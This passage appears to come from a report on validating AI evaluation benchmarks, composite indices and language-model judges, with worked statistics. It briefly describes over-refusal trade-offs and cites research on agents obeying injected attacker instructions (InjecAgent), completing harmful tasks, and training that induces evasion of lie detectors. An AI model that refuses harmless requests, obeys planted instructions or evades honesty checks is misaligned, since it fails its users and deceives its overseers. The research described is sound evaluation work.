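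The second test compared OpenAI models with Anthropic models. If an item measures only refusal, models from the two developers with the same overall refusal ability should be equally likely to pass it. The researchers sorted the 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by ability and compared the two groups within each band. Thirteen items showed a difference, at a cut-off that would flag one or more items by chance only 5% of the time. When the researchers matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one item still showed a difference.

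Most of the apparent differences between developers may therefore come from combining unlike behaviours in one score. Stewart and colleagues don't regard this as proven, because they estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were testing, which could hide real differences. The groups are also small, and models from the same developer are not independent of each other. Two language-model judges produced all the labels, so some of the patterns could be judging errors.

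### Whether one agent-safety score can replace another

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, took Kane's approach and tested one particular use. A developer who chooses a model for an AI agent may look at a single safety benchmark, which makes sense only if other safety benchmarks would rank the models similarly. The researchers ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Eighteen models completed three of them:

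- R-Judge asks a model to read records of agents' actions and decide whether they are unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

The rankings differed widely, as these three models show. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
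|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but it had the worst specificity on R-Judge and was the second worst on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well because it can't finish the task. Wang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of "low harmful-task completion", which is a better name than "safety". They don't take the disagreement to mean that any of the benchmarks is invalid, since each tests a different behaviour. But a developer can't substitute one for another.

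R-Judge's main metric has a separate problem. It is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision ÷ (sensitivity + precision)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with usable results, although the program's Youden's J is 0.

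An evaluator's choice of metric also determines whether R-Judge looks like a test of general capability. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge but only 0.16 with specificity.

Wang and colleagues next compared the scores with outside measures, after adjusting for general knowledge. AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 (19 models, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with a test of whether models comply with forbidden requests when users try to trick them into it. This is good convergent evidence, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests but use different prompts and scoring methods. The evidence doesn't extend to safety in general, since AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13.

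After adjusting for general knowledge, the researchers found no clear relationship between any of the three safety benchmarks and success on ordinary customer-service tasks. This is what discriminant evidence would look like, but with so few models the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge's specificity and AgentHarm had already disappeared when the researchers included more models, with the correlation changing from −0.64 among the first seven models to +0.02 among 18.

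### How often safety benchmarks define what they measure

Both accounts of validity require evaluators to define the property. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. They classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. A benchmark can define its property well without drawing on any of these, so the other 62% aren't necessarily invalid, but their users have less information for judging whether the items cover the right behaviour.

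Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as proxies of proxies, because designers reduce an idea such as "harm" to a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number. In 68% of the benchmarks, each test is a single exchange, although many harms develop over a longer conversation.

Yu and colleagues' figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show how poorly a refusal rate on test requests can reflect harm in real use. The model refused 80.6% of test requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, which makes violence look like the bigger problem. But in a collection of real conversations, sexual content accounted for 5.93% of queries and violence for 0.79%. If the model refused real requests at the same rates, the sexual requests it answered would make up about 0.90% of all queries (0.152 × 0.0593) and the violent ones about 0.15%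 (0.194 × 0.0079). Their own table ranks violence above sexual content, but its results for these two categories don't follow from the refusal rates and frequencies listed beside them.

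## How much weight a proxy should get in a composite score

A single benchmark usually covers only part of a broad property such as safety, so designers often combine several into one composite score. The weight they give each component can differ a lot from the influence it actually has. In the first honesty composite for systems A and B, for example, the experts' result had a third of the weight but contributed nothing to A's lead.

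### Scaling, weighting and aggregation

Statisticians who rank countries on things like competitiveness have dealt with these choices for decades. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced a widely used guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results, including the scaling, weighting and aggregation that turn separate scores into one number.

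Scaling puts the components into common units. Min–max scaling gives the lowest-scoring system 0 and the highest 1, so if three systems score 80, 85 and 90 on a test, their scaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a system that scores 20 changes those to 0.86, 0.93 and 1. The gap between the best and worst of the original three shrinks from 1 to 0.14, so the test has a seventh of its former influence on their ranking, although its weight hasn't changed. According to the handbook, extreme values can become unintended benchmarks in this way.

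Fixed end points avoid this problem, but where they are set still matters. On the scale that Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Briefcase, a 100-point gap in rating is worth 0.75 points in its index. If the upper end of the scale were 1,500 instead of 2,500, the same gap would be worth 1.5 points, with the weight still at 15%. The company says it may change these settings as models improve.

Designers can also standardise each component by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every component has the same spread. This is risky for a proxy that barely distinguishes the systems, because standardising enlarges its random errors along with any real differences.

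The simplest way to combine the scaled components is the arithmetic mean, in which a high score in one component makes up for a low score in another. A geometric mean multiplies the n components and takes the nth root, which penalises uneven results. Raschka lists the four category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4, in the Artificial Analysis index:

arithmetic mean = (40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) ÷ 4 = 26.05

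geometric mean = (40.6 × 18.9 × 13.0 × 31.7)^(1/4) = 23.7

A model that scored 25 in every category would rank below Mistral Large 4 on the arithmetic mean and above it on the geometric mean. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a geometric mean of ten abilities so that a system can't get a high score from a few strong areas.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to errors in low-scoring components than in high-scoring ones. If a judge marked Mistral Large 4 three points too low in science, its weakest category, the arithmetic mean would fall by 0.75 and the geometric mean by 1.5. The same error in its strongest category would lower the geometric mean by only about 0.45. Designers who choose a geometric mean therefore need the most accurate measurements in the categories where systems score lowest.

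A latent-ability model replaces fixed weights with weights estimated from the data. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted a common version to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks:

chance of passing an item = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. For a given set of items, the ability estimate depends only on the sum of the a values of the items passed. An item with a discrimination of 2 therefore counts four times as much as one with 0.5.

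An item gets a high discrimination if its results follow the overall pattern. This is useful when the pattern reflects the target property. But if one judge favours the same systems on most items, that bias is part of the pattern, and the fitting procedure gives more weight to the items it affects.

### Nominal and effective weight

A component's nominal weight is the one in the formula, and its effective weight is its actual influence on the ranking. Suppose two uncorrelated components each have a nominal weight of 50%. Systems' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on a coding test and 10 points on a judge's rating of style. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the contributions to the composite's variance are:

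coding: (0.5 × 2)² = 1

style: (0.5 × 10)² = 25

The style rating supplies 25 of the 26 units, or about 96%. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on style, even though a reader would think that coding and style count equally. To give them equal influence, the designer would have to weight coding at 83% and style at 17%, or standardise both.

If the components are correlated, a component's share of the variance also depends on how it moves with the others:

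effective weight = nominal weight × covariance with the composite ÷ variance of the composite

The covariance of two variables is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. It can be negative, so a component with a positive nominal weight can have a negative effective weight.

Three of the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied could produce this result. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its correlations with the other two lie between −0.67 and −0.77. If an index standardised all three and weighted them equally, and OR-Bench-Hard's correlation with each of the others were −0.72, the composite would correlate at 0.85 with each refusal test and at −0.32 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that are better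 at answering these harmless requests would then tend to get lower totals.

The designer could average the two refusal tests first, then weight that average and OR-Bench-Hard equally. The composite would then correlate at 0.32 with each refusal test and 0.39 with OR-Bench-Hard. That is fairer, but readers can't learn much about any of the three tests from a composite so weakly correlated with all of them.

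Across the eight benchmarks, one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The researchers call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They warn that an unweighted average counts similar benchmarks several times and hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests. If a model became stricter and gained 10 points on each of those five but lost 10 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average would rise by 5 points (40 ÷ 8), even if the change made it less useful.

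### A proxy with a fifth of the weight

Suppose the research group builds a broader composite score for systems A and B. Validated components carry 80% of the weight, and A leads by 2 points on them. An unvalidated proxy carries the other 20%. The systems are equal on the property the proxy is meant to measure, but the proxy scores B 15 points higher than A.

A's lead = 0.80 × 2 − 0.20 × 15 = 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4

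B therefore appears to be 1.4 points ahead. The order flips when the proxy's contribution outweighs that of the validated components, which happens at a weight of:

w = 2 ÷ (2 + 15) = 0.118

Any weight above about 12% puts the wrong system first. The limit is lower when the systems' scores on the validated components are closer. If A led by half a point on those components, a weight of just over 3% would reverse the order.

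Readers can do the same calculation without knowing the size of the error. If the group publishes the component scores, anyone can work out that A leads when the proxy's weight is below 12% and B leads when it is above 12%. This is more useful than the single total because it shows that the ranking depends on whether readers trust the proxy.

### Several components graded by one judge

Four components weighted at 5% each may be no safer than one weighted at 20% if the same judge grades all four.

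Suppose the judge's random errors typically shift the gap between A and B by 4 points on each component, and the judge also favours B by 5 points on every component. Averaging four components reduces the random error to 2 points, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 1 point, but the bias stays at 5 points. Designers should therefore add up the weights of all components that share a judge, and use that total when they work out how large an error would reverse the ranking of A and B.

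A shared bias can also make a composite look more trustworthy than it is. If a judge is biased towards B's writing style, B will score well on honesty, helpfulness and planning. An evaluator could take the agreement between these components as evidence that they measure a common ability.

The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how hard it is to rule this out. They scored each benchmark with the grader its creators prescribed, and the three groups of benchmarks they found match three kinds of grader:

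| Group | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text-scoring model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

Real differences in behaviour probably explain much of the grouping, since a model that refuses more requests of every kind will do better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard. But Do-Not-Answer, which was designed to test refusal of harmful requests, was grouped with TruthfulQA instead of the other refusal tests. Regrading the answers to all eight benchmarks with one type of grader, and then with another, would show how much of the pattern depends on the grading. The researchers say that their names for the groups summarise statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

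Using judges from different companies can reduce only the errors that the judges don't share. In the study of agents that reported their teammates' mistakes, three capable judges all reproduced the same fault. The reliable check is to compare the judge with experts on every component and for every system, then see whether its errors consistently favour one system.

### The case for giving an unvalidated proxy no weight

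The argument for leaving out an unvalidated proxy has four premises:

1. A score's name tells readers that differences in the score reflect differences in the target property.
2. Any weight above zero allows the proxy to change the score, and in a close comparison to change the order.
3. Without validation, nobody knows how large the proxy's errors are or which system they favour.
4. Evaluators shouldn't publish a ranking under the property's name if an error of unknown size could have decided it.

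It follows that an unvalidated proxy should have a weight of zero until someone has compared it with direct observation.

Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute, because evaluators usually know something about a proxy before they validate it. A judge that grades short answers against an answer key is less likely to be 15 points off than one that rates honesty from tone. This is a good reason to validate the honesty judge first, but without validation, evaluators can only make a plausible guess at either judge's accuracy.

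**Leaving a property out also distorts the score.** Suppose B really is 15 points better on the property in the example above. Then the proxy is accurate, B deserves its 1.4-point lead, and a composite without the proxy wrongly puts A first. Omitting a property has the same effect as giving every system the same score on it. The OECD handbook warns that data with large measurement errors can lead to disputable conclusions, and that ignoring dimensions that are hard to measure can lead to inappropriate policies.

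This objection shows that the group can't claim a composite without the proxy covers the whole property, but not that including the proxy would make the composite more accurate. The group can, for example, call its score "coding and factual accuracy" and state that it has no validated measure of honesty. Readers then know what is missing, whereas they couldn't spot an error that the proxy added to the total.

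In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that equal weights often predict outcomes about as well as fitted ones, as long as people choose relevant components, put them on a common scale and know whether each one should raise or lower the score. For example, if the ideal weights for two standardised, uncorrelated components are in the ratio 2 to 1, a composite with equal weights still correlates at 0.95 with the ideal one. Someone could conclude that evaluators should include the proxy and not worry about its exact weight.

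Dawes's argument is a good reason not to fuss over the weights of validated components, but it only works if each component ranks systems in the right direction. If two components should count equally and one ranks systems backwards, the composite's correlation with the ideal one falls to 0. Evaluators can't assume that an unvalidated proxy has the right direction, as the backwards rankings from EleutherAI's linear probes showed.

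**A small weight is a compromise.** The idea is that the proxy probably contains some information, so it should count a little. Suppose the property deserves 20% of the composite and systems typically differ on it by about 5 points. Leaving it out then typically puts the gap between two systems off by 0.20 × 5, or 1 point. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the real differences and favour neither system on average, the best weight is:

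20% × 5² ÷ (5² + typical error²)

The table shows the result for three sizes of error, with the other components unchanged.

| Typical error in the proxy's gap | Best weight | Error in the total at the best weight | Error at the full 20% | Error with no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 17% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 5 points | 10% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 points | 2% | 0.95 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

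A reduced weight can therefore be better than none, but the right weight could be anywhere from 2% to 17%, depending on the proxy's error, which only validation can measure. If the proxy is poor, even the best weight is hardly better than leaving it out, and a weight of 10% chosen because it feels cautious would be worse than leaving it out.

An unvalidated proxy should get zero weight by default in a ranking that people will use to choose between systems. A research team can reasonably give a promising one some weight in private decisions, such as which of two training runs to investigate first, because a wrong guess wastes only a little of the team's time.

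### Ways to set the weights

Once evaluators have decided which components to admit, they can weight them in several ways or report them separately.

| Method | What determines the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Nothing beyond the choice of components | Counts a behaviour twice if two components measure it |
| Expert weights | How important specialists or users consider each component | Experts can judge importance, but not the size of a proxy's errors |
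| Reliability-based weights | How precisely each component measures | Can reward a judge that repeats the same mistake |
| Regression weights | How well each component predicts an outside outcome | Needs many systems and a trustworthy outcome |
| Separate reporting | The reader's own priorities | Readers who must pick one system still have to weigh the results |

Equal weights suit components that measure different behaviours of similar importance. Designers should group near-duplicate components first, or they will give the most weight to whatever behaviour is easiest to write benchmarks for. Weights chosen by experts are better when comparing the components requires a value judgement. Data cannot settle how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, so designers should say who chose the weights and why.

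Reliability-based weights are safe only if "reliability" means agreement with reference labels. Rewarding consistency alone would give extra weight to judges whose scores stay stable when style changes but also fail to reflect changes in substance. Researchers rarely have results for enough systems to estimate regression weights well, although regression seems the most objective method. With four components and a dozen systems, the fitted weights would largely reflect chance. The weights also need to be fitted to the outcome the composite is meant to measure, because fitting them to a product's popularity would make the composite a popularity score.

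The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators value a single figure because it attracts attention and summarises a complex reality, while non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook doesn't take a side. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting results separately when benchmarks measure distinct abilities, and ask evaluators to justify the weights of any composite they still publish.

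When one system beats another on every component, any set of positive weights ranks it higher, so the choice of weights matters only when systems have different strengths. In that case, separate results and the range of weights at which each system would lead are more informative than a total. If a single number is unavoidable, equal weights or weights set by experts seem the best choice for the validated components, and unvalidated proxies can appear beside the total.

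### Testing a composite against outside signals

Designers can also check whether a composite score predicts something that isn't in its formula. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tests this with a composite score for 50 AI agents. The score gives 35% of the weight to benchmark results, 25% to adoption (such as downloads), 20% to the tone of online comments and 20% to how actively developers maintain the product. The researchers say they chose these weights by judgement.

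The researchers tested whether the score predicts how widely developers use an agent. They used only the benchmark and comment components, on 35 agents, because the adoption and maintenance components already contain GitHub data and would have made the test circular.

| Outside signal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub | 0.52 |
| Questions on Stack Overflow, a programming help site | 0.49 |
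| Installations in the code editor VS Code | 0.44 |

With only 35 agents, the correlation with GitHub stars could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The correlation with installations is even weaker evidence, because only 11 of the agents had any. Removing the circular components was right, but it left 45% of the weight untested. The test therefore supports the two remaining components as predictors of popularity, but it doesn't validate the full composite. The signals are also imperfect, since people may ask more questions about an agent because it is confusing, and Stack Overflow posts also feed into the comment component.

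Another comparison used the eleven agents with published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark discussed earlier. The full composite's rank correlation with those scores was only 0.03. Removing the adoption component raised it to 0.57. The benchmark component alone reached 0.95, but a high figure was almost guaranteed because that component includes SWE-bench Verified.

Gao and colleagues explain that some of the most capable agents, including OpenAI Codex, had no public repository or package to measure. The formula gives these agents an adoption score of 0, the same as an agent that nobody uses. Codex's total was 0.464, below OpenHands at 0.530. If Codex had Claude Code's adoption score of 0.368, its total would rise by 0.25 × 0.368 to 0.556, above that of OpenHands. The researchers describe the zeros as a measurement limitation and advise readers to consult benchmark rankings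 as well. Leaving the adoption component out for these agents, or marking their totals as incomplete, would be better than treating missing data as zero adoption.

The team also raised and lowered each weight by 10 percentage points, and no agent moved by more than one rank. This common test is worth doing, but it shows only that the exact weights don't matter much. It couldn't reveal the problem with Codex, because an adoption score of 0 contributes nothing at any weight.

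### The Artificial Analysis index

Of the 60% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that language models help to grade, half depends on a single judge.

| Grader | Components and weights | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%), GDP.pdf (5%) | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna, together with test suites | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) | 15% |
| Panels of three models | AA-Briefcase (15%) | 15% |
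| Programs only | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), CritPt v2 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | 40% |

For the AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond components, GPT-5.6 Luna compares an answer with a known correct one, which is fairly easy. GDP.pdf, which tests whether models can work with long professional documents, is more sensitive to judging errors because the judge checks each answer against about 13 criteria on average, and the answer must meet all of them to pass. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria it should accept, a flawless answer would pass only about 88% of the time (0.99^13).

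For AA-Briefcase, the company uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards submissions from a judge's own model family. Only one of the three decides each verdict, rather than all three voting, so a judge's bias still enters the score but affects only about a third of the verdicts.

If GPT-5.6 Luna favoured one system over another by 3.3 points on all three of its components, the gap between their totals would shift by 1 point. The leading models scored 53, 53, 51 and 50 in version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index. If the gaps in version 5 are similar, a bias of that size could change the order of models a point apart, but reversing a 2-point lead would take a bias of nearly 7 points.

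The methodology is unusually open about its judges, naming the models and their settings, but its entries for the five judged components give no error rates against human experts, either overall or for each system. Readers can see how much of the index depends on judges, but not how accurate those judges are. Artificial Analysis says it is confident that the index is a more useful overall comparison of language models than any other existing metric. A test against an outside outcome, like the one for AgentPulse, would help support that claim.

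### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a latent-ability model for its index. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method places models and benchmarks on one scale and can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. An arithmetic mean would need every model's result on every benchmark, or a rule for filling the gaps.

The method takes benchmark scores as given, so it can adjust for an easy benchmark but not for a judge that favoured a particular model. The benchmarks' fit to a common scale isn't evidence that their graders were right, so the index depends on how well each benchmark's creators validated their grading.

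Two versions of the index can also give the same model different scores. Another set of notes, *Epoch AI*, describes an internal version at the AI company Anthropic that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

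Anthropic's index estimates how much of the company's own AI research its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined work records, including Slack messages, and reported that AL4 work rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

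Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is a judge's output with no other component to balance it. The company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

If the judge had often mistaken lower levels for AL4 in February, it would have reported more than 1%. With the same error rates in August, nearly all of the 26% would be real. But the error rates may have changed, because by August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and the more work there is near the boundary with AL4, the more chances a lenient judge has to rate AL3 work as AL4.

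The result also depends on whether an index of this kind counts tasks or hours. In an invented example, Claude leads 26 two-hour tasks and people lead 74 ten-hour tasks. Claude leads 26% of the work when it is counted in tasks, but only about 7% when it is counted in hours (52 ÷ 792).

Anthropic did a more direct check in a study of how people use its programming tool Claude Code. It had a model classify each session, then compared the labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes. This figure covers only the sessions given that label, so it doesn't measure how many coding sessions the model missed. As a similar check on the R&D index, the staff who supervised the work could rate a random sample of tasks from both February and August without seeing the model's ratings.

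## Why a validated proxy has to be checked again

The research group measured its judge's error rates with one version of the judge, one set of instructions, one set of questions, and answers from two systems. The rates apply only to that combination. Any part of it can change while evaluators still report the score under the same name. They may not notice a change to the judge, because its supplier can update the model without announcing it.

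### What each change can do

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three language models scored the same research proposals under identical instructions. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. If the scores were used to pick the best 30% of proposals, upgrading the judge would replace 37% to 59% of the selection. Some of that change is noise, since the same version picks a somewhat different set when run twice, but the upgrades added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond this noise.

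An upgrade can also make a judge's old error rates useless even when it improves the judge. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma were better than the old ones at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. But Gemma had become stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so no single adjustment would convert its old scores into new ones. Evaluators can't assume that a newer version is better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges and found no statistically detectable gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

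Rewriting a judge's instructions can change its scores more than replacing the model. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), telling a judge to mark more strictly lowered its average score for the overall quality of summaries by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 26% of the summaries kept the same score. Switching to a different model from the same company moved the averages by less than 0.08. Even rewording the instructions without changing their meaning can affect scores. In Zhang and Yang's study, one such rewording restored part of the new Mistral-Small's range of scores but made no difference to the old version.

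The type of item matters too. The same Mistral-Small that barely distinguished between proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that models trained specifically to grade did worse on questions that weren't in their training data. Judges trained on answers from weaker models were also less accurate on mathematics answers from stronger ones, and retraining them on the stronger models' answers helped. The study didn't cover general-purpose judges, which may be less affected.

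New systems can make a validation out of date within weeks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose questions on which models were expected to score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored in that range, though the benchmark still ranked models well. Lies also become rarer as systems improve, so a smaller share of the judge's flags is correct even if its error rates stay the same.

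### Error rates measured on a different kind of item

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess the comments that human and AI reviewers made on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers also wanted to know how often two reviewers of a paper make the same criticism. This meant comparing 65,704 pairs of comments, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge.

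They validated the judge on 164 hand-labelled pairs. It recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs and 91 of the 94 non-matching ones, giving a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. In 85 of the labelled pairs both comments came from AI reviewers, and in the other 79 one came from an AI and one from a human. None consisted of two human comments. The researchers nevertheless used these error rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction for every kind of pair, and they call this "a plausible but untested assumption". These are the results for comments by different reviewers:

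| Pair | Judged the same | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| Human and AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| AI and AI | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

According to the corrected figures, AI reviewers repeat one another about six times as often as human reviewers do. The next table shows the human figure for other values of specificity, with sensitivity and the AI figure unchanged.

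| Specificity on human pairs | Corrected human overlap | AI overlap ÷ human overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.968 (as assumed) | 3.4% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 1.2% | 17 |
| 0.94 | 0% | undefined |

AI reviewers overlap more than human reviewers do in every row, but the size of the difference depends heavily on a number that nobody measured.

One reason to expect the first row to be closest is that in 27 of the 94 non-matching labelled pairs (29%), both comments were about the same part of the paper, which makes them easier to mistake for a match. Among non-matching human pairs, the corrected share is only about 9%. If all three of the judge's false alarms came from those 27 pairs, its specificity on human pairs would be about 0.99 rather than 0.968. Experts could tell which figure is closer by reading 100 of the human pairs that the judge called matching. About half would really match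 at a specificity of 0.968, and about 84% at 0.99.

### When people reward a high score

The changes described so far are ordinary drift. Nobody makes them to influence the proxy, so they may raise or lower a system's score. Once a high score brings customers or prestige, developers have a reason to favour any change that raises it, even if it does so only because of the proxy's errors.

This can happen even when nobody intends to exploit the proxy. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a system and releases the one with the highest proxy score. The versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and so do the proxy's errors. The winner will typically score about 6.5 points above the average version, but only half of that lead reflects better quality. The rest is luck, as was part of the score of the best of ten sets of judge instructions. Testing on more items won't remove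 it if the errors come from a consistent bias, such as one towards a particular version's writing style.

Training directly on the proxy puts more pressure on it than selection does, because selection can only choose among the versions a developer has built, whereas training repeatedly changes a system in whatever direction the proxy rewards. The system may end up producing answers unlike any in the validation set, for which the measured error rates are a poor guide. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector could produce either outcome, depending partly on the detector's accuracy. Milder pressure may do little harm. When Zhang and Yang revised proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback, they detected no gain specific to that judge, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest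 one.

Test designers faced this problem long before language models. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) and elsewhere, deliberately challenged e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring engine. They concluded in *Stumping E-Rater* that it could fail if it were the only method of scoring a high-stakes test. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, reports that e-rater gave the highest mark to an essay that human raters gave the lowest. ETS has since fixed that fault, and later versions of e-rater flag some essays of this kind. Comparing e-rater with human raters on ordinary essays could not have revealed the weakness, because ordinary students hadn't written with the engine in mind.

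A proxy that counts towards a published score should stay out of training where possible. If a developer has trained or selected a system with it, experts need to label that system's own answers before the score counts.

### A scheme for rechecking

The research group could recheck its judge in five ways:

1. Have the current judge regrade a fixed set of old answers that experts have already labelled.
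2. Have experts label a random sample of new answers.
3. Have them read extra answers on which the judge conflicts with other evidence.
4. Collect fresh labels for each new system.
5. Decide in advance which results would suspend the judge.

The fixed set, which Li calls an anchor set, makes it possible to tell a change in the judge from a change in the systems. The old answers and their expert labels stay the same, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the experts' shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which a newer model replaced the judge partway through. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in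 only 4 of 60 streams of each type.

Anchors can't show whether the judge makes new kinds of mistakes on new systems, because they contain only old answers. For that, experts need to label new ones. If they check 300 random verdicts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A few errors raise the limit quickly:

| Errors in 300 items | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
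|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

A clean result is weaker evidence about rare failures. If 5% of the answers are lies, a sample of 300 contains about 15. Even if the judge catches all 15, it could be missing up to 18% of lies in general (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). A clean result is also weak evidence about any one system when the sample covers many. If the 300 items are split evenly across ten systems, each system has 30, and 30 correct verdicts only show that the judge's error rate on that system is below about 10%.

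Extra reading is most useful where a second judge disagrees, a probe flags an answer or a user complains. Suppose a second judge disagrees with the first on 80 of 1,000 new answers. Experts read all 80 and find 30 errors by the first judge, then read a random 100 of the other 920 and find 2 more. Each of those 2 represents 9.2 errors among the 920, so the estimated error rate is (30 + 18.4) ÷ 1,000, or about 4.8%.

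Until experts have labelled some of a new system's own answers, the group can list that system's score as provisional.

### When to suspend a component

To admit the judge, the group required the lower end of the interval for Youden's J to be at least 0.5. It could recheck the judge against the same limit in two stages. Experts first label 100 random answers from each system. If the lower end is below 0.5 for any system, they label 200 more from that system and recalculate with all 300. If it is still below 0.5, the judge's weight is set to zero for every system, because total scores with different components wouldn't be comparable.

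The second stage prevents many false alarms. For a system that lies a quarter of the time, a judge whose J is still 0.70 would miss the limit more than a third of the time on 100 answers, but only about 2% of the time on 300. Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. At 2% per check, twelve monthly checks of one system would wrongly suspend a sound judge in about one year out of five. Li found that the common practice of retesting at the 5% level after every new observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

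Zhang and Yang propose a response that depends on what has changed. If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, or it barely separates sound items from flawed ones, evaluators shouldn't use it. If its ranking of items differs from the old version's by more than two runs of the same version differ from each other, they should regrade everything or keep the old version. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, they can adjust for the shift.

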